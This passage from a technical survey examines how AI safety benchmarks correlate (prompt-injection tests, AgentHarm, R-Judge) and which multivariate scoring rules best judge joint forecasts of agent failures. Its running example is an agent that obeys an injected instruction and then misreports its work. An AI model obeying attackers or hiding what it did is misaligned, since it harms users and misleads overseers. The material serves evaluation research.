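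Desai and colleagues note that concepts such as bias may have several dimensions, in which case two good safety benchmarks can agree only weakly. For a joint forecast, a label like "refusal" is therefore a poor guide to how strongly two metrics will correlate.

### Correlations from a handful of agents

Agent tests are expensive, so studies of them cover fewer models and the correlations they find are much less stable. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran up to 22 models from nine organisations on four benchmarks. R-Judge tests whether a model can identify unsafe behaviour in records of agents' actions. InjecAgent and AgentDojo test resistance to prompt injection, and AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task the agent completes. Only five models had AgentDojo results, and 18 had results on all three other benchmarks.

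Across 18 models, the rank correlation between false-alarm results on R-Judge and results on AgentHarm was +0.02. It ranged from −0.22 to +0.39 when the researchers left out each organisation's models in turn. With only seven models, the correlation had been −0.64. There seemed to be a trade-off, because models that rarely raised false alarms tended to do badly on AgentHarm.

The original figure needs no special explanation, because a quarter of all seven-model groups drawn from the 18 have a correlation of at least 0.5 in absolute value, which is roughly what chance would produce if the two metrics were unrelated. For two unrelated metrics, 95% of correlations fall within ±0.75 in a sample of seven independent models, within ±0.47 for 18, within ±0.27 for 53 and within ±0.17 for 134. By that standard, the 0.89 between HarmBench and SORRY-Bench is unlikely to be due to chance, the −0.64 could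 easily have been luck, and the +0.02 is compatible with a moderate correlation in either direction.

Too few test items could also cause the disagreement, but Wang and colleagues found little sign of this. When they split each of the three benchmarks in half, the two halves ranked the models almost identically. So the benchmarks do rank these 18 models differently, though it is unknown how they would rank other models.

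Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, had the best AgentHarm score of the 18 models but the worst R-Judge score for recognising harmless records, because it labelled 96% of them unsafe. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so a weak model can score well without refusing anything.

Two metrics from the same benchmark can correlate differently with MMLU, a test of general knowledge. On R-Judge, the correlation was 0.71 for balanced accuracy, which averages the results on safe and unsafe records, and 0.16 for the share of safe records that the model recognised. The second correlation was 0.85 across the first nine models, so a developer who stopped there would have concluded that recognising harmless behaviour depends almost entirely on general knowledge.

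In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) compared twelve more recent models on AgentHarm, AgentDojo, InjecAgent and ODCV-Bench, which tests whether an agent breaks rules to meet a performance target. They measured how well the benchmarks' rankings agreed using Kendall's W, which is 1 when the rankings are identical. W was 0.10 for the eleven models with complete results, and they concluded that the rankings were no more alike than random ones.

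But four unrelated rankings would give a W of 0.25 on average, not 0. A value of 0.10 corresponds to an average correlation of −0.2 between pairs of benchmarks, so if anything the rankings were slightly opposed. InjecAgent could contribute little to agreement or disagreement because ten of the eleven models had the same score of zero successful attacks.

The result also depends heavily on AgentDojo. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had an attack success rate of 100% there and 0% on InjecAgent, although both benchmarks test prompt injection. Li and colleagues attribute this to very capable agents following all instructions, including the attacker's. A reversed scale would produce the same pattern. They calculated attack success as one minus the benchmark's security score, which is correct only if a high security score means that the attack failed. Recalculating W from their rounded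 results, without adjusting for ties, gives 0.15, and reversing the AgentDojo column raises it to 0.45. This doesn't show that the column is reversed, but it is a reason not to rely on the figure of 0.10.

### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from the benchmarks themselves. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench are nearly two versions of one test. R-Judge tests whether a model can spot unsafe behaviour in a record, while AgentHarm tests whether it will carry out a harmful task, and a model can do both. Agent-safety measures that cover the same behaviour can agree. After adjusting for general knowledge, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between AgentHarm and a test of compliance with harmful requests under jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). That figure comes from 19 models, and resampling the organisations gave an interval from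 0.17 to 0.97.

The trade-off between refusal and over-refusal is the most consistent finding for chat models. Fonseca Rivera et al. and Desai et al. both report it from large groups of these models. But it may not extend to agents. Among 17 of Wang et al.'s models, AgentHarm scores had almost no correlation (−0.01) with over-refusal on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that look dangerous.

Correlations between metrics also depend on which models are compared. Models ranging from tiny open ones to the largest commercial ones differ greatly in both safety training and ability, and metrics that respond to those differences will correlate. Checkpoints of a single model may differ in other ways. Wang and colleagues found that the correlation between general knowledge and resistance to jailbreaks within six organisations ranged from −0.40 at Meta, Google and Mistral to +0.80 at Qwen. Each organisation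 contributed only four to eight models, so much of this range could be due to chance. None of the four studies measures how metrics correlate across variants of one model, which is the group a developer chooses from.

The choice of what counts as a high score can change the average correlation between benchmarks, even when the models stay the same. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues show this with HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard. If a high score means good performance on each, the three correlations average (0.89 − 0.67 − 0.77)/3, or −0.18. If a high score means strictness on each, which reverses OR-Bench-Hard, they average +0.78. Both averages are accurate, but the first suits a developer who wants good performance on all three, and the second suits a statistician looking for a common cause. A joint forecast can use either scoring direction as long as everyone who supplies data uses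 the same one. Reversing a metric by mistake turns a prediction that two failures rarely coincide into a prediction that they usually do.

### Estimating many correlations from few models

Forecasting many metrics together requires the correlation between every pair. Fifty-six metrics have 56 × 55/2 = 1,540 pairs, and Desai and colleagues had 53 models from which to estimate these correlations. Statisticians put such estimates in a covariance matrix, a square table with the variance of each metric on the diagonal and the covariance of each pair elsewhere. Computing the Mahalanobis distance, or the logarithmic score of a forecast that follows a multivariate normal distribution (the bell curve for several quantities), requires inverting this matrix, which is impossible with 56 metrics and only 53 models.

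Two points always lie on a line, so a correlation computed from two models' failure rates is perfect. Similarly, three points always lie in a plane, and the results of 53 models span at most 52 dimensions. With 56 metrics, there are therefore at least four independent weighted combinations of metrics on which all 53 models have identical scores. The estimated variance of each combination is zero, so a forecast based on the estimated covariance matrix would assign zero probability to the next model scoring differently on any of them. The matrix also can't be inverted, because that would require dividing by zero.

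Desai and colleagues avoided the problem because they studied correlations pair by pair and never needed the inverse. Their reduced set of 48 benchmarks might allow an inverse, but not a usable one. For independent, normally distributed results from n models on k metrics, the inverse of the sample matrix is too large on average by a factor of

(n − 1) / (n − k − 2).

With 53 models and 48 metrics, the factor is 52/3, or about 17. An ordinary new model would have a squared Mahalanobis distance about 17 times as large as it should be and would look like an extreme outlier. With Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' 134 models and eight benchmarks, the factor is only 1.07. The true error is probably larger in both cases, because models from one family resemble each other and carry less information than the same number of unrelated models.

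A factor model reduces the number of quantities to estimate. It assumes that every metric is a weighted sum of a few common factors plus a part of its own that is unrelated to everything else. The correlation between two metrics then follows from their weights, called loadings. If refusal strictness were the only factor, with a loading of 0.9 on one metric and −0.8 on another, their correlation would be 0.9 × (−0.8) = −0.72. For 56 metrics and three uncorrelated factors, the model has 221 free parameters, while the full covariance matrix has 1,596 variances and covariances. The model's covariance matrix can also be inverted if every metric has some variance of its own.

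A factor model ignores any dependence that its factors don't capture. If two benchmarks use the same faulty judge, their errors will coincide, and the factor model won't account for this unless one of its factors reflects the judge. A very small group of AI models may not support a factor model at all. Wang and colleagues ran a standard test for the number of factors on three safety scores and two capability scores for 18 models, and the test retained no factors.

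Shrinkage keeps the full matrix but pulls it towards a simpler one:

shrunken estimate = (1 − λ) × sample estimate + λ × target.

The target is often a matrix with the same variances and no correlations. λ is between 0 and 1 and should be larger when the data are scarcer. Any λ above zero makes the matrix invertible, because the target adds variance to the combinations of metrics that had none.

Suppose a forecaster believed, before seeing any data, that correlations between agent-safety metrics are centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.3. Given a correlation measured on seven models, the forecaster's best estimate is about 35% of the observed value. This would have shrunk the −0.64 between R-Judge and AgentHarm to −0.22, much closer to the +0.02 that Wang and colleagues later found. With 134 models the forecaster would keep 92%, so the 0.89 between HarmBench and SORRY-Bench would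 become 0.82. That probably makes the estimate worse, since the two benchmarks test nearly the same thing. A forecaster with good reason to expect a strong correlation can choose a shrinkage target that reflects it, such as a factor model, instead of shrinking towards independence.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used a similar method on their benchmark items, shrinking extreme estimates of discrimination towards ordinary values. To test it, they split the models in half, picked the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half, and checked how much of that discrimination remained in the other. Without shrinkage, 28% remained for AdvBench and 38% for HarmBench. With shrinkage, 68% and 76% remained.

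## How the main multivariate rules work

Multivariate scoring rules differ in which parts of a joint forecast they use. The logarithmic score uses only the probability of the outcome that occurred. The Dawid-Sebastiani score uses the forecast's means and covariances, and the energy and variogram scores use distances between outcomes. These choices determine which errors a rule can detect and how it behaves when the metrics have different units.

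The agent with two yes/no metrics is a convenient test because the sum of the Brier scores couldn't separate forecast A, the true distribution, from forecast B, which has the right failure rates but assumes the failures are independent. A new forecast, C, makes roughly the opposite mistake. It overstates both failure rates, at 15% instead of 10%, but its correlation between the failures, 0.45, is very close to the true 0.44.

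| Outcome of one run | A (true) | B (independent) | C (rates too high) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both failures | 5% | 1% | 8% |
| Injection failure only | 5% | 9% | 7% |
| Misreporting only | 5% | 9% | 7% |
| No failure | 85% | 81% | 78% |

The useful quantity is a forecast's excess, or divergence from A, which is its expected score minus A's. The scores in this example come from the formulas, not from any published evaluation.

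### The logarithmic score

For a joint forecast P with density p, the logarithmic score is

LogS(P, y) = −log p(y).

With yes/no metrics, p(y) is simply the probability that the forecast gave to the combination that occurred. The rule is strictly proper for any forecast that has a density or a table of probabilities. Here are the scores for A and B, using natural logarithms:

| Outcome | How often it occurs | A's score | B's score |
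|---|---|---|---|
| Both failures | 5% | 2.996 | 4.605 |
| Exactly one failure | 10% | 2.996 | 2.408 |
| No failure | 85% | 0.163 | 0.211 |

B does better than A whenever exactly one failure occurs, because it gave those outcomes 9% each instead of 5%. It loses more on the double failures. The expected scores are

A: 0.05 × 2.996 + 0.10 × 2.996 + 0.85 × 0.163 = 0.588

B: 0.05 × 4.605 + 0.10 × 2.408 + 0.85 × 0.211 = 0.650.

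The excess is 0.063, or 11% of A's expected score. This is the mutual information of the two metrics, which is zero only if they are independent.

The logarithmic score depends only on the probability that the forecast assigned to the outcome that occurred. If both failures occur, a forecaster who put most of her probability on "injection failure only" gets no credit for predicting the injection failure. Waghmare and Ziegel show that the logarithmic score is essentially the only differentiable proper rule with this property. If an outcome occurs that the forecast gave zero probability, the score is infinite, and no number of good forecasts can bring the average back down.

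Changing the units of every metric, or of only one, doesn't change the differences between forecasts' log scores. If a developer rates harm from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 10, the density of every forecast falls to a tenth, so every score rises by the same amount, log 10.

The harder requirement is supplying a density, because many forecasters can only supply samples, such as a thousand simulated runs. To score these, a developer has to estimate a density from them, usually by placing a small bump of probability around each sample and adding the bumps up. Jordan and colleagues warn that the result can depend heavily on the chosen width of the bumps when the outcome lies in the tails of the forecast, and that the problem gets worse when the forecast covers several quantities. Rare and severe harms are likely to lie in the tails.

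### The Dawid-Sebastiani score

A forecaster may know the average of each metric and how the metrics vary together, but not the full distribution. The statisticians Dawid and Sebastiani proposed a rule in 1999 that needs nothing more:

DSS(P, y) = log det Σ + (y − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (y − μ).

Here μ is the list of forecast means and Σ is the forecast covariance matrix. The second term is the squared Mahalanobis distance between the outcome and the forecast mean. A forecaster can shrink that distance by inflating her variances, but the first term penalizes this because the logarithm of det Σ rises as the forecast spreads out. If an honest forecaster doubles all her standard deviations, the distance term falls by 0.75 per metric on average, but the first term rises by log 4, or 1.39, per metric.

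For a multivariate normal forecast, this is the logarithmic score times two, plus a constant. For other forecasts it is proper but usually not strictly proper, since two distributions with the same means and covariances always tie. Pic, Dombry and colleagues (2024), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation*, note that it becomes strictly proper within any convex class of distributions that these two quantities fully determine. (A class is convex if every mixture of its members also belongs to it.)

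Two yes/no metrics form such a class. The two failure rates and the covariance fix all four probabilities, so the Dawid-Sebastiani score can tell A from B. Each metric has variance 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The covariance is 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04 under A and zero under B, so the determinants are

A: 0.09² − 0.04² = 0.0065

B: 0.09² = 0.0081.

The distance term averages 2 for both forecasts, so the excess is log(0.0081/0.0065), or 0.22. Expressing this as a percentage of A's score would be meaningless because that score is negative (−3.04).

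Changing the units of one metric shifts every forecast's score by the same amount, as with the logarithmic score. The rule's weakness is that it needs the inverse Σ⁻¹, which doesn't exist if a forecaster gives any metric a variance of zero, for example by predicting that a variant will never refuse a harmless request. The inverse also doesn't exist if she predicts that two metrics will always agree. If the covariance matrix is computed from samples, the number of samples must be well above the number of metrics, for the same reason that 53 models were too few to estimate a matrix for 56 benchmarks.

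### The energy score

The energy score is the CRPS with straight-line distances between vectors:

ES(P, y) = E‖X − y‖ − ½ E‖X − X′‖.

X and X′ are again two independent draws from the forecast. The rule is strictly proper for all distributions whose mean distance from the origin is finite, and every forecast of yes/no metrics meets this condition.

For two yes/no metrics, draws that differ on one metric are 1 apart and draws that differ on both are √2, or 1.414, apart. The expected scores need only three averages:

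| Pair of draws | Differ on exactly one metric | Differ on both | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both from A | 18.0% | 9.0% | 0.3073 |
| One from A, one from B | 24.4% | 5.8% | 0.3260 |
| Both from B | 29.5% | 3.2% | 0.3410 |

Since outcomes follow A, the expected scores are

A: 0.3073 − ½ × 0.3073 = 0.1536

B: 0.3260 − ½ × 0.3410 = 0.1555.

The excess is 0.0019, or 1.2% of A's expected score. It is small because, in every row of the table, the two draws have an 18% chance of differing on any given metric. If a difference on both metrics counted as 2, all three average distances would be 0.36 and the forecasts would tie. Their energy scores differ only because a difference on both metrics counts as √2, the diagonal of a unit square.

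The general form raises each distance to a power β between 0 and 2. In the example, the excess is

0.0064 − 0.0032 × 2^(β/2),

which is 0.0019 at β = 1 and 0.0026 at β = ½. It disappears at β = 2, where the score becomes the squared error of the forecast means and no longer depends on the rest of the distribution. A smaller power therefore helps somewhat with dependence, though most applications use β = 1.

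The choice of distance also matters. Waghmare and Ziegel describe a family that replaces ‖x‖ with (Σ|xⱼ|^α)^(1/α) and say its members are strictly proper for every β up to and including α. That range should exclude β = α, because the outer power then cancels, the distance becomes a plain sum over the metrics, and the score becomes a sum of single-metric scores. With α = β = 1 and yes/no metrics, it is exactly the sum of the Brier scores that couldn't separate A from B.

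Multiplying every metric by the same number c multiplies the score by c^β and leaves rankings unchanged, but rescaling only one metric changes its influence. If the developer records an injection failure as 10 instead of 1, perhaps to match a severity scale, almost all the distance between runs comes from that metric, so B's excess falls from 1.2% of A's expected score to 0.3%. The usual remedy is to divide each metric by a typical spread, such as its standard deviation across earlier models. Each divisor has to be the same for all forecasts and fixed beforehand, since a forecaster who could choose it could lower her penalty.

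The energy score works directly on samples. Jordan and colleagues compute it from m simulated outcomes x₁, …, x_m as

(1/m) Σ ‖xᵢ − y‖ − (1/(2m²)) Σ Σ ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖.

The double sum includes each sample's distance to itself, which is zero. This makes the second term too small on average, by 10% if there are ten samples. Waghmare and Ziegel give a version that divides by 2m(m − 1) instead and has the correct average. This matters when one forecaster submits ten simulated runs and another submits a thousand, because the first formula gives the smaller set a worse score on average even if both come from the same distribution.

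### The variogram score

Scheuerer and Hamill introduced the variogram score in 2015 because they wanted a rule that responds more strongly to errors in dependence. It considers the metrics in pairs and checks whether the forecast predicted how far apart the two results in each pair would be:

VS(P, y) = Σ wᵢⱼ (|yᵢ − yⱼ|^p − E|Xᵢ − Xⱼ|^p)².

The sum runs over all pairs i and j. The first term in the bracket is the actual gap between metrics i and j, raised to a power p, and the second is the average of that same quantity under the forecast. The weights wᵢⱼ are zero or positive and let the developer emphasise particular pairs. Jordan and colleagues give 0.5 and 1 as typical values of p. Like the energy score, the rule needs only samples from the forecast.

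With yes/no metrics, the gap is 1 if exactly one of the two fails and 0 otherwise, so p makes no difference. The score for a pair is then the Brier score for the event "exactly one of these two fails". This event has probability 10% under A and 18% under B:

A: 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.0900

B: 0.0900 + (0.18 − 0.10)² = 0.0964.

The excess is 0.0064 per pair, or 7% of A's expected score, compared with 1.2% under the energy score. (The formula as usually written counts each pair twice, which doubles both expected scores but not the percentage.)

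The drawback of this greater sensitivity is that the score depends only on gaps. If a forecaster predicts severities of 2 and 3 on two harm scales and the outcome is 6 and 7, the gap is 1 both times and she gets a perfect score. Pic and colleagues note that the score can't detect a bias that is equal across all components. The rule is therefore proper but not strictly proper. Yes/no metrics have a similar problem. A forecast that both failures will occur in 85% of runs and neither in 5% describes a disastrous agent, but it ties with A because each forecast gives a 10% chance of exactly one failure.

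The variogram score should therefore be combined with a score that evaluates the marginals, and the sum of the Brier scores is a natural choice. For two yes/no metrics, the failure rates and the chance of exactly one failure determine all four probabilities, so adding the variogram score to the Brier scores gives a strictly proper rule, even though neither part is strictly proper alone.

The difference between two metrics also has to be meaningful. In weather forecasting, where the rule originated, the components are often the same quantity at different places, such as temperature in two towns. But the difference between a severity rating of 7 and a refusal coded as 1 is arbitrary. Yes/no metrics avoid this problem because they all share the same two values. For mixed benchmarks, the developer has to put the metrics on a common scale first, and the choice of scale affects the ranking.

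### The family behind these two rules

The energy and variogram scores are both kernel scores. A kernel score starts from a function h(x, x′) that measures how different two outcome vectors are, and uses it in the same way as the energy score uses distance:

S(P, y) = E h(X, y) − ½ E h(X, X′).

The energy score uses h(x, x′) = ‖x − x′‖^β. Allen, Ginsbourger and Ziegel (2022), in *Evaluating forecasts for high-impact events using transformed kernel scores*, show that the variogram score belongs to the family too, with

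h(x, x′) = Σ wᵢⱼ (|xᵢ − xⱼ|^p − |x′ᵢ − x′ⱼ|^p)².

For one pair, the first term of the kernel score is then the squared error of the forecast gap plus the gap's variance. The second term subtracts that variance, which leaves the variogram score. The Brier score is also a kernel score. Allen and colleagues use this shared structure to build weighted versions of these scores that emphasize high-impact outcomes.

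Not every measure of difference gives a proper rule. The condition is that for any outcomes x₁, …, xₙ and any weights c₁, …, cₙ that add up to zero,

Σ Σ cᵢ cⱼ h(xᵢ, xⱼ) ≤ 0.

The weights are the differences between two forecasts' probabilities. From A to B, the four probabilities change by −0.04, +0.04, +0.04 and −0.04, which add up to zero because each forecast's probabilities sum to 1. With the energy score's distances, the double sum is −0.0037. The excess is always minus half of this sum, here 0.0019, so the condition is equivalent to requiring that no forecast has a negative excess. The rule is strictly proper if the sum is zero only when the two forecasts are identical.

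So the excess doesn't depend on which forecast is true. If the failures were independent and the forecaster announced A, her excess under the energy score would still be 0.0019. Under the logarithmic score, it would fall from 0.063 to 0.051. Waghmare and Ziegel prove that, under mild conditions, kernel scores are the only proper rules with this symmetry.

A developer can design a kernel for a particular purpose. The simplest kernel sets h to 1 for any two different vectors of results and to 0 for matching ones, which gives half the Brier score over all combinations of results. In the two-metric example, that Brier score has an excess of 0.0064, or 2.4% of A's expected score of 0.27. Other kernels, such as 1 − exp(−‖x − x′‖²/λ), level off as outcomes get further apart, which stops one extreme result from dominating the average. But someone has to choose λ, and the ranking can change if the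 metrics change units without a matching change in λ. Waghmare and Ziegel show that the energy scores are the only kernel scores that avoid this dependence on units while treating all positions and directions alike.

### Scoring dependence separately

Ziel and Berk (2019), in *Multivariate Forecasting Evaluation*, propose splitting the forecast in two before scoring it. By a result called Sklar's theorem, any joint distribution consists of its marginal distributions and a copula, which contains the dependence. To isolate the copula, they replace each result yₕ by

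uₕ = Fₕ(yₕ),

the share of results on metric h that are no larger than yₕ. A severity higher than 70% of severities becomes 0.7. The transformed metrics all run from 0 to 1, so their original scales no longer matter. Squaring every severity rating, for example, would leave the copula unchanged.

Ziel and Berk then score the marginals with the CRPS and the copula with a multivariate rule such as the energy score. They combine the two by multiplication:

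marginal-copula score = (sum of marginal scores) × (copula score).

They prefer this to addition because the CRPS has the metric's units and the copula score has none, so their relative weight in a sum would depend on the units used.

They state that the product is strictly proper when every marginal distribution is continuous. This seems to be wrong if the scores are multiplied separately for each run. The copula score then acts as an outcome-dependent weight on the marginal score, and Allen and colleagues point out that weighting a proper score by the outcome makes it improper. Runs with extreme results tend to have higher copula scores, so they count for more. A forecaster could therefore lower her expected product by predicting extreme results more often than she believes they occur. Averaging each score over all runs before multiplying removes this incentive.

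The formula for uₕ is also hard to use in practice because it requires the true marginal distribution. Nobody knows that distribution, so the developer has to estimate it from the same kind of data that the forecast is supposed to predict.

The approach does not work for yes/no metrics. A metric that fails 10% of the time has only two possible values of u, 0.9 for a pass and 1 for a failure. The data then determine the copula at only one point, where it equals 0.85, the probability that neither metric fails. Infinitely many copulas have that value there, and all of them fit the true distribution equally well. Even with continuous results, strict propriety depends on the copula being unique.

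Ranks have a similar problem because 90% of runs are tied. A developer could break the ties by giving each pass a random value between 0 and 0.9 and each failure a random value between 0.9 and 1. This makes the marginals continuous, but most of the variation is now noise. The correlation between the two metrics falls from 0.44 to 0.12, so a rule designed to be sensitive to dependence would be applied to data with much weaker dependence.

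### Conditional scores and scores built from parts

Another way to capture dependence is to score the metrics in sequence. Roordink and Hess (2024), in *Scoring rule nets*, define the Conditional CRPS, which for two metrics is

CRPS(P(Y₁), y₁) + CRPS(P(Y₂ | Y₁ = y₁), y₂).

The first term scores the forecast for metric 1. The second scores the forecast for metric 2 after updating it on the outcome of metric 1. For yes/no metrics, both terms are Brier scores. In the example, the first term is the same for A and B, with an expected value of 0.09. A gives a 50% probability that the agent misreports its work if it has followed an injected instruction, and 5.6% if it hasn't. B gives 10% in both cases. The second term has an expected value of 0.0722 for A and 0.09 for B, so B's expected total is 0.0178 higher than A's total of 0.1622, a difference of 11%.

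The rule is proper for any choice of conditions. Roordink and Hess prove that it is strictly proper for discrete distributions and for continuous ones with a density, as long as there is some order in which each metric is scored given all the earlier ones. The proof doesn't cover benchmarks that combine yes/no results with continuous ones, and they show that no version is strictly proper for every distribution. Conditioning on all the earlier results is difficult with many metrics, so in their experiments they condition on one metric at a time. That version isn't guaranteed to be strictly proper with three or more metrics. The score is infinite if the forecast gave zero probability to a result that the rule conditions on.

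Pic and colleagues take a more flexible approach, building scoring rules from two operations. Transformation replaces the outcome vector with a simpler quantity and scores the forecast of that quantity. Aggregation adds up several scores with non-negative weights. Both keep a rule proper. Transformation also keeps it strictly proper if no two outcome vectors turn into the same value. A weighted sum is strictly proper if at least one score with a positive weight is strictly proper for the joint forecast. The variogram score uses both operations, transforming each pair of metrics into the gap between them and adding up the squared errors.

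For safety testing, useful transformations include whether any metric failed, how many metrics failed, and whether one particular combination of failures occurred. The Brier score for "both failures" has an expected value of 0.0475 under A and 0.0491 under B, an excess of 3.4%. For "at least one failure" the excess is only 1.3%. Each score measures only how well its own event was forecast, but its result is easy to interpret. A forecaster who does well on the "both failures" score is good at predicting double failures, whereas a good energy score could have several explanations. Pic and colleagues recommend using several such scores alongside a strictly proper rule. They also caution that quantities with larger scales can dominate a sum. Sums of Brier scores have this problem to a mild degree, since each score's scale depends on how often the failure occurs.

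### How the rules rank the two wrong forecasts

| Rule | A's expected score | B's excess (share of A's score) | C's excess | Better of B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of Brier scores | 0.180 | 0 | 0.0050 | B |
| Logarithmic | 0.588 | 0.063 (11%) | 0.016 | C |
| Dawid-Sebastiani | −3.04 | 0.22 | 0.13 | C |
| Energy (β = 1) | 0.154 | 0.0019 (1.2%) | 0.0040 | B |
| Variogram, one pair | 0.090 | 0.0064 (7%) | 0.0016 | C |
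| Conditional CRPS | 0.162 | 0.0178 (11%) | 0.0033 | C |

B has the right failure rates and the wrong dependence, and C has the opposite errors. The energy score ranks B higher, but the logarithmic score ranks C higher, with an excess for B four times as large as for C. Both rules are strictly proper, and more data would only make their conflicting rankings more certain.

A developer who mainly wants accurate failure rates might accept the energy score's ranking. But if the danger is an agent that obeys an attacker and then hides it, B is the more misleading forecast, because it predicts only a fifth as many double failures as actually occur. C predicts 60% too many, which at least errs on the side of caution.

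The percentages measure how large an error looks on each rule's own scale. They don't show how many runs it takes to detect the error, since that also depends on how much the scores vary from run to run.

### When there are more than two yes/no metrics

With d yes/no metrics there are 2^d possible combinations of results, often called cells. The eight benchmarks that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used would give 256 cells if each unit of evaluation could produce a yes/no result on all eight, and 20 metrics would give 1,048,576. A thousand simulated runs can fill at most a thousand cells, so with 20 metrics most cells would have an estimated probability of zero, and any outcome in one of those cells would make the logarithmic score infinite.

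The forecaster can avoid this with a statistical model that gives every cell some probability. One option is an item response model, which assumes that failures are independent once the agent's ability is known, and averages over the possible abilities. Another is to mix the simulated forecast with a small amount of probability spread evenly over all cells. In both cases, the score partly reflects the method for filling empty cells. The energy and variogram scores don't need either method, because they use distances between the simulated runs and the outcome.

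Rules that look only at pairs have a different limitation. Suppose three metrics each fail in 10% of runs, and every pair fails together in 5%. These numbers are compatible with two very different agents:

| Failures in one run | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 0% | 5% |
| Exactly two | 15% | 0% |
| Exactly one | 0% | 15% |
| None | 85% | 80% |

The Dawid-Sebastiani score doesn't distinguish these distributions, because their means and covariances are identical. The variogram score doesn't either, even combined with the Brier scores for the three metrics. If the second distribution is true and a forecaster announces the first, her excess is zero under all of these rules. Her excess is 0.0049 under the energy score, about 2.3% of the true distribution's expected score, and infinite under the logarithmic score, because she gave triple failures zero probability. If triple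 failures are the main concern, the developer can also score them directly as a single event.

### Choosing a rule for the data

| Rule | Strictly proper? | What the forecaster supplies | Effect of the metrics' scales | Safety data it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | Yes | A density, or a probability for every cell | None on rankings | A few yes/no metrics recorded on the same run |
| Dawid-Sebastiani | Only if means and covariances determine the distribution | Means and an invertible covariance matrix | None on rankings | Roughly bell-shaped benchmark scores for whole models, with few metrics |
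| Energy | Yes, with a finite mean distance and 0 < β < 2 | Samples | Metrics with larger scales dominate | Many yes/no metrics, or severity ratings on one scale |
| Variogram | No | Samples | Metrics must share a scale | Pairs of yes/no failures, with Brier scores to check the rates |
| Marginal-copula | Claimed for continuous metrics, but doubtful if multiplied run by run | Marginals and a copula, usually as samples | None on the copula part | Continuous scores with few ties; unsuitable for yes/no items |
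| Conditional CRPS | Yes for discrete or continuous metrics, if each is scored given all earlier ones | Conditional distributions | Metrics with larger scales dominate | A few yes/no metrics with a natural order, such as an attack succeeding and then the agent hiding it |
| Transformed and aggregated scores | Usually not | Samples, or the probability of the chosen event | Depends on the parts | One combination of failures that matters most |

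## How much data the rules need to tell forecasts apart

A proper rule favours the true forecast on average, but with a limited number of runs, a wrong forecast can win by luck. In the two-metric example, forecast B has the right failure rates but wrongly treats the failures as independent. B still beats the true forecast, A, on average variogram score 32% of the time after 20 runs and 7% of the time after 100 runs.

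### Comparing two forecasters on the same runs

The developer usually scores both forecasters on the same runs and subtracts A's score from B's for each run. She divides the average difference by its standard error, which for n independent runs is the standard deviation of the differences divided by √n. In a one-sided test at the 5% level, she concludes that A is better if the result exceeds 1.645.

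The economists Diebold and Mariano published the general version of this test in 1995. It accounts for correlation between the differences from one case to the next, which an ordinary standard error leaves out. Safety benchmarks have this correlation when their prompts come in clusters, so 1,000 runs on related prompts carry less information than 1,000 independent runs.

Under the logarithmic score, the difference is +1.61 when both failures occur, −0.59 when exactly one occurs and +0.05 when neither does. The average is 0.063 and the standard deviation is 0.40. With 100 runs the standard error is 0.040, so the test will detect that B is worse only 46% of the time. This probability is the test's power. For a power of 80%, the developer needs

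n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × (standard deviation / average)²

runs, which comes to 255. If each forecaster were scored on a separate set of runs, each set would need about 3,590. The scores themselves vary much more from run to run than the differences do.

The table gives results from the same formula for the other rules and for forecast C, which overstates both failure rates but gets the correlation almost right. These are calculations for this example, not published results, and they assume independent runs and exactly stated forecasts.

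| Rule | B's excess (share of A's score) | Runs needed to detect B | Runs needed to detect C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 11% | 255 | 694 |
| Dawid-Sebastiani | – | 340 | 826 |
| Energy | 1.2% | 348 | 623 |
| Variogram | 7% | 348 | 1,391 |
| Conditional CRPS | 11% | 364 | 664 |
| Brier score for "both failures" | 3.4% | 734 | 1,305 |
| Sum of Brier scores | 0 | No number is enough | 643 |

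The energy and variogram scores need the same number of runs to detect B, although B's percentage excess is six times as large under the variogram score. When two forecasts agree on both failure rates, each rule's score difference depends only on whether exactly one failure occurred. The energy difference is 0.293 times the variogram difference on every run, so its mean and standard deviation are smaller by the same factor and the test result is the same. A rule with a larger percentage excess can even need more runs. The Brier score for "both failures" has almost three times the energy score's excess but needs twice as many runs.

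The logarithmic score needs the least data to detect B, but not to detect C. Neyman and Pearson proved in 1933 that comparing log scores is the best way to test one fully specified distribution against another. Their theorem doesn't cover the paired test, which tests whether two forecasts have the same expected score.

### The dispute over the energy score

Much of the energy score's poor reputation comes from small percentage differences like those in *Discrimination ability of the Energy score* (Pinson and Tastu, 2013). Pinson and Tastu simulated 1,000 outcomes from a two-variable normal distribution and scored a perfect forecast and a flawed one on each outcome, using 1,000 random draws from each forecast. When the variables were perfectly correlated and the flawed forecast assumed independence, its expected energy score was only about 7% worse. When the true correlation was 0.8 and the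 flawed forecast assumed 0.4, its score was less than 2% worse. Errors in the mean had a far larger effect, but the ones they tested were as large as many standard deviations.

Scheuerer and Hamill tested their variogram score in *Variogram-Based Proper Scoring Rules for Probabilistic Forecasts of Multivariate Quantities* (2015), using normal and Poisson distributions with 5 or 15 variables. They compared three versions of the variogram score with the energy and Dawid-Sebastiani scores, and only the variogram score with p = 0.5 ranked the forecasts correctly throughout.

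Ziel and Berk repeated the two-variable experiment with 512 outcomes and 16,384 draws per forecast, and got the same small percentages. When the true correlation was −0.8 and the forecast said 0.3, the energy score rose by 5%, the variogram score by about 25% and the Dawid-Sebastiani score by about 175%. They then ran the Diebold-Mariano test on the same scores, and most of the gap disappeared. With a true correlation of 0, the table gives the smallest errors that produced an average difference of about four standard errors:

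| Rule | Forecast correlation too low | Forecast correlation too high |
|---|---|---|
| Dawid-Sebastiani | −0.4 | 0.4 |
| Energy | −0.5 | 0.4 |
| Variogram | −0.5 | 0.6 |

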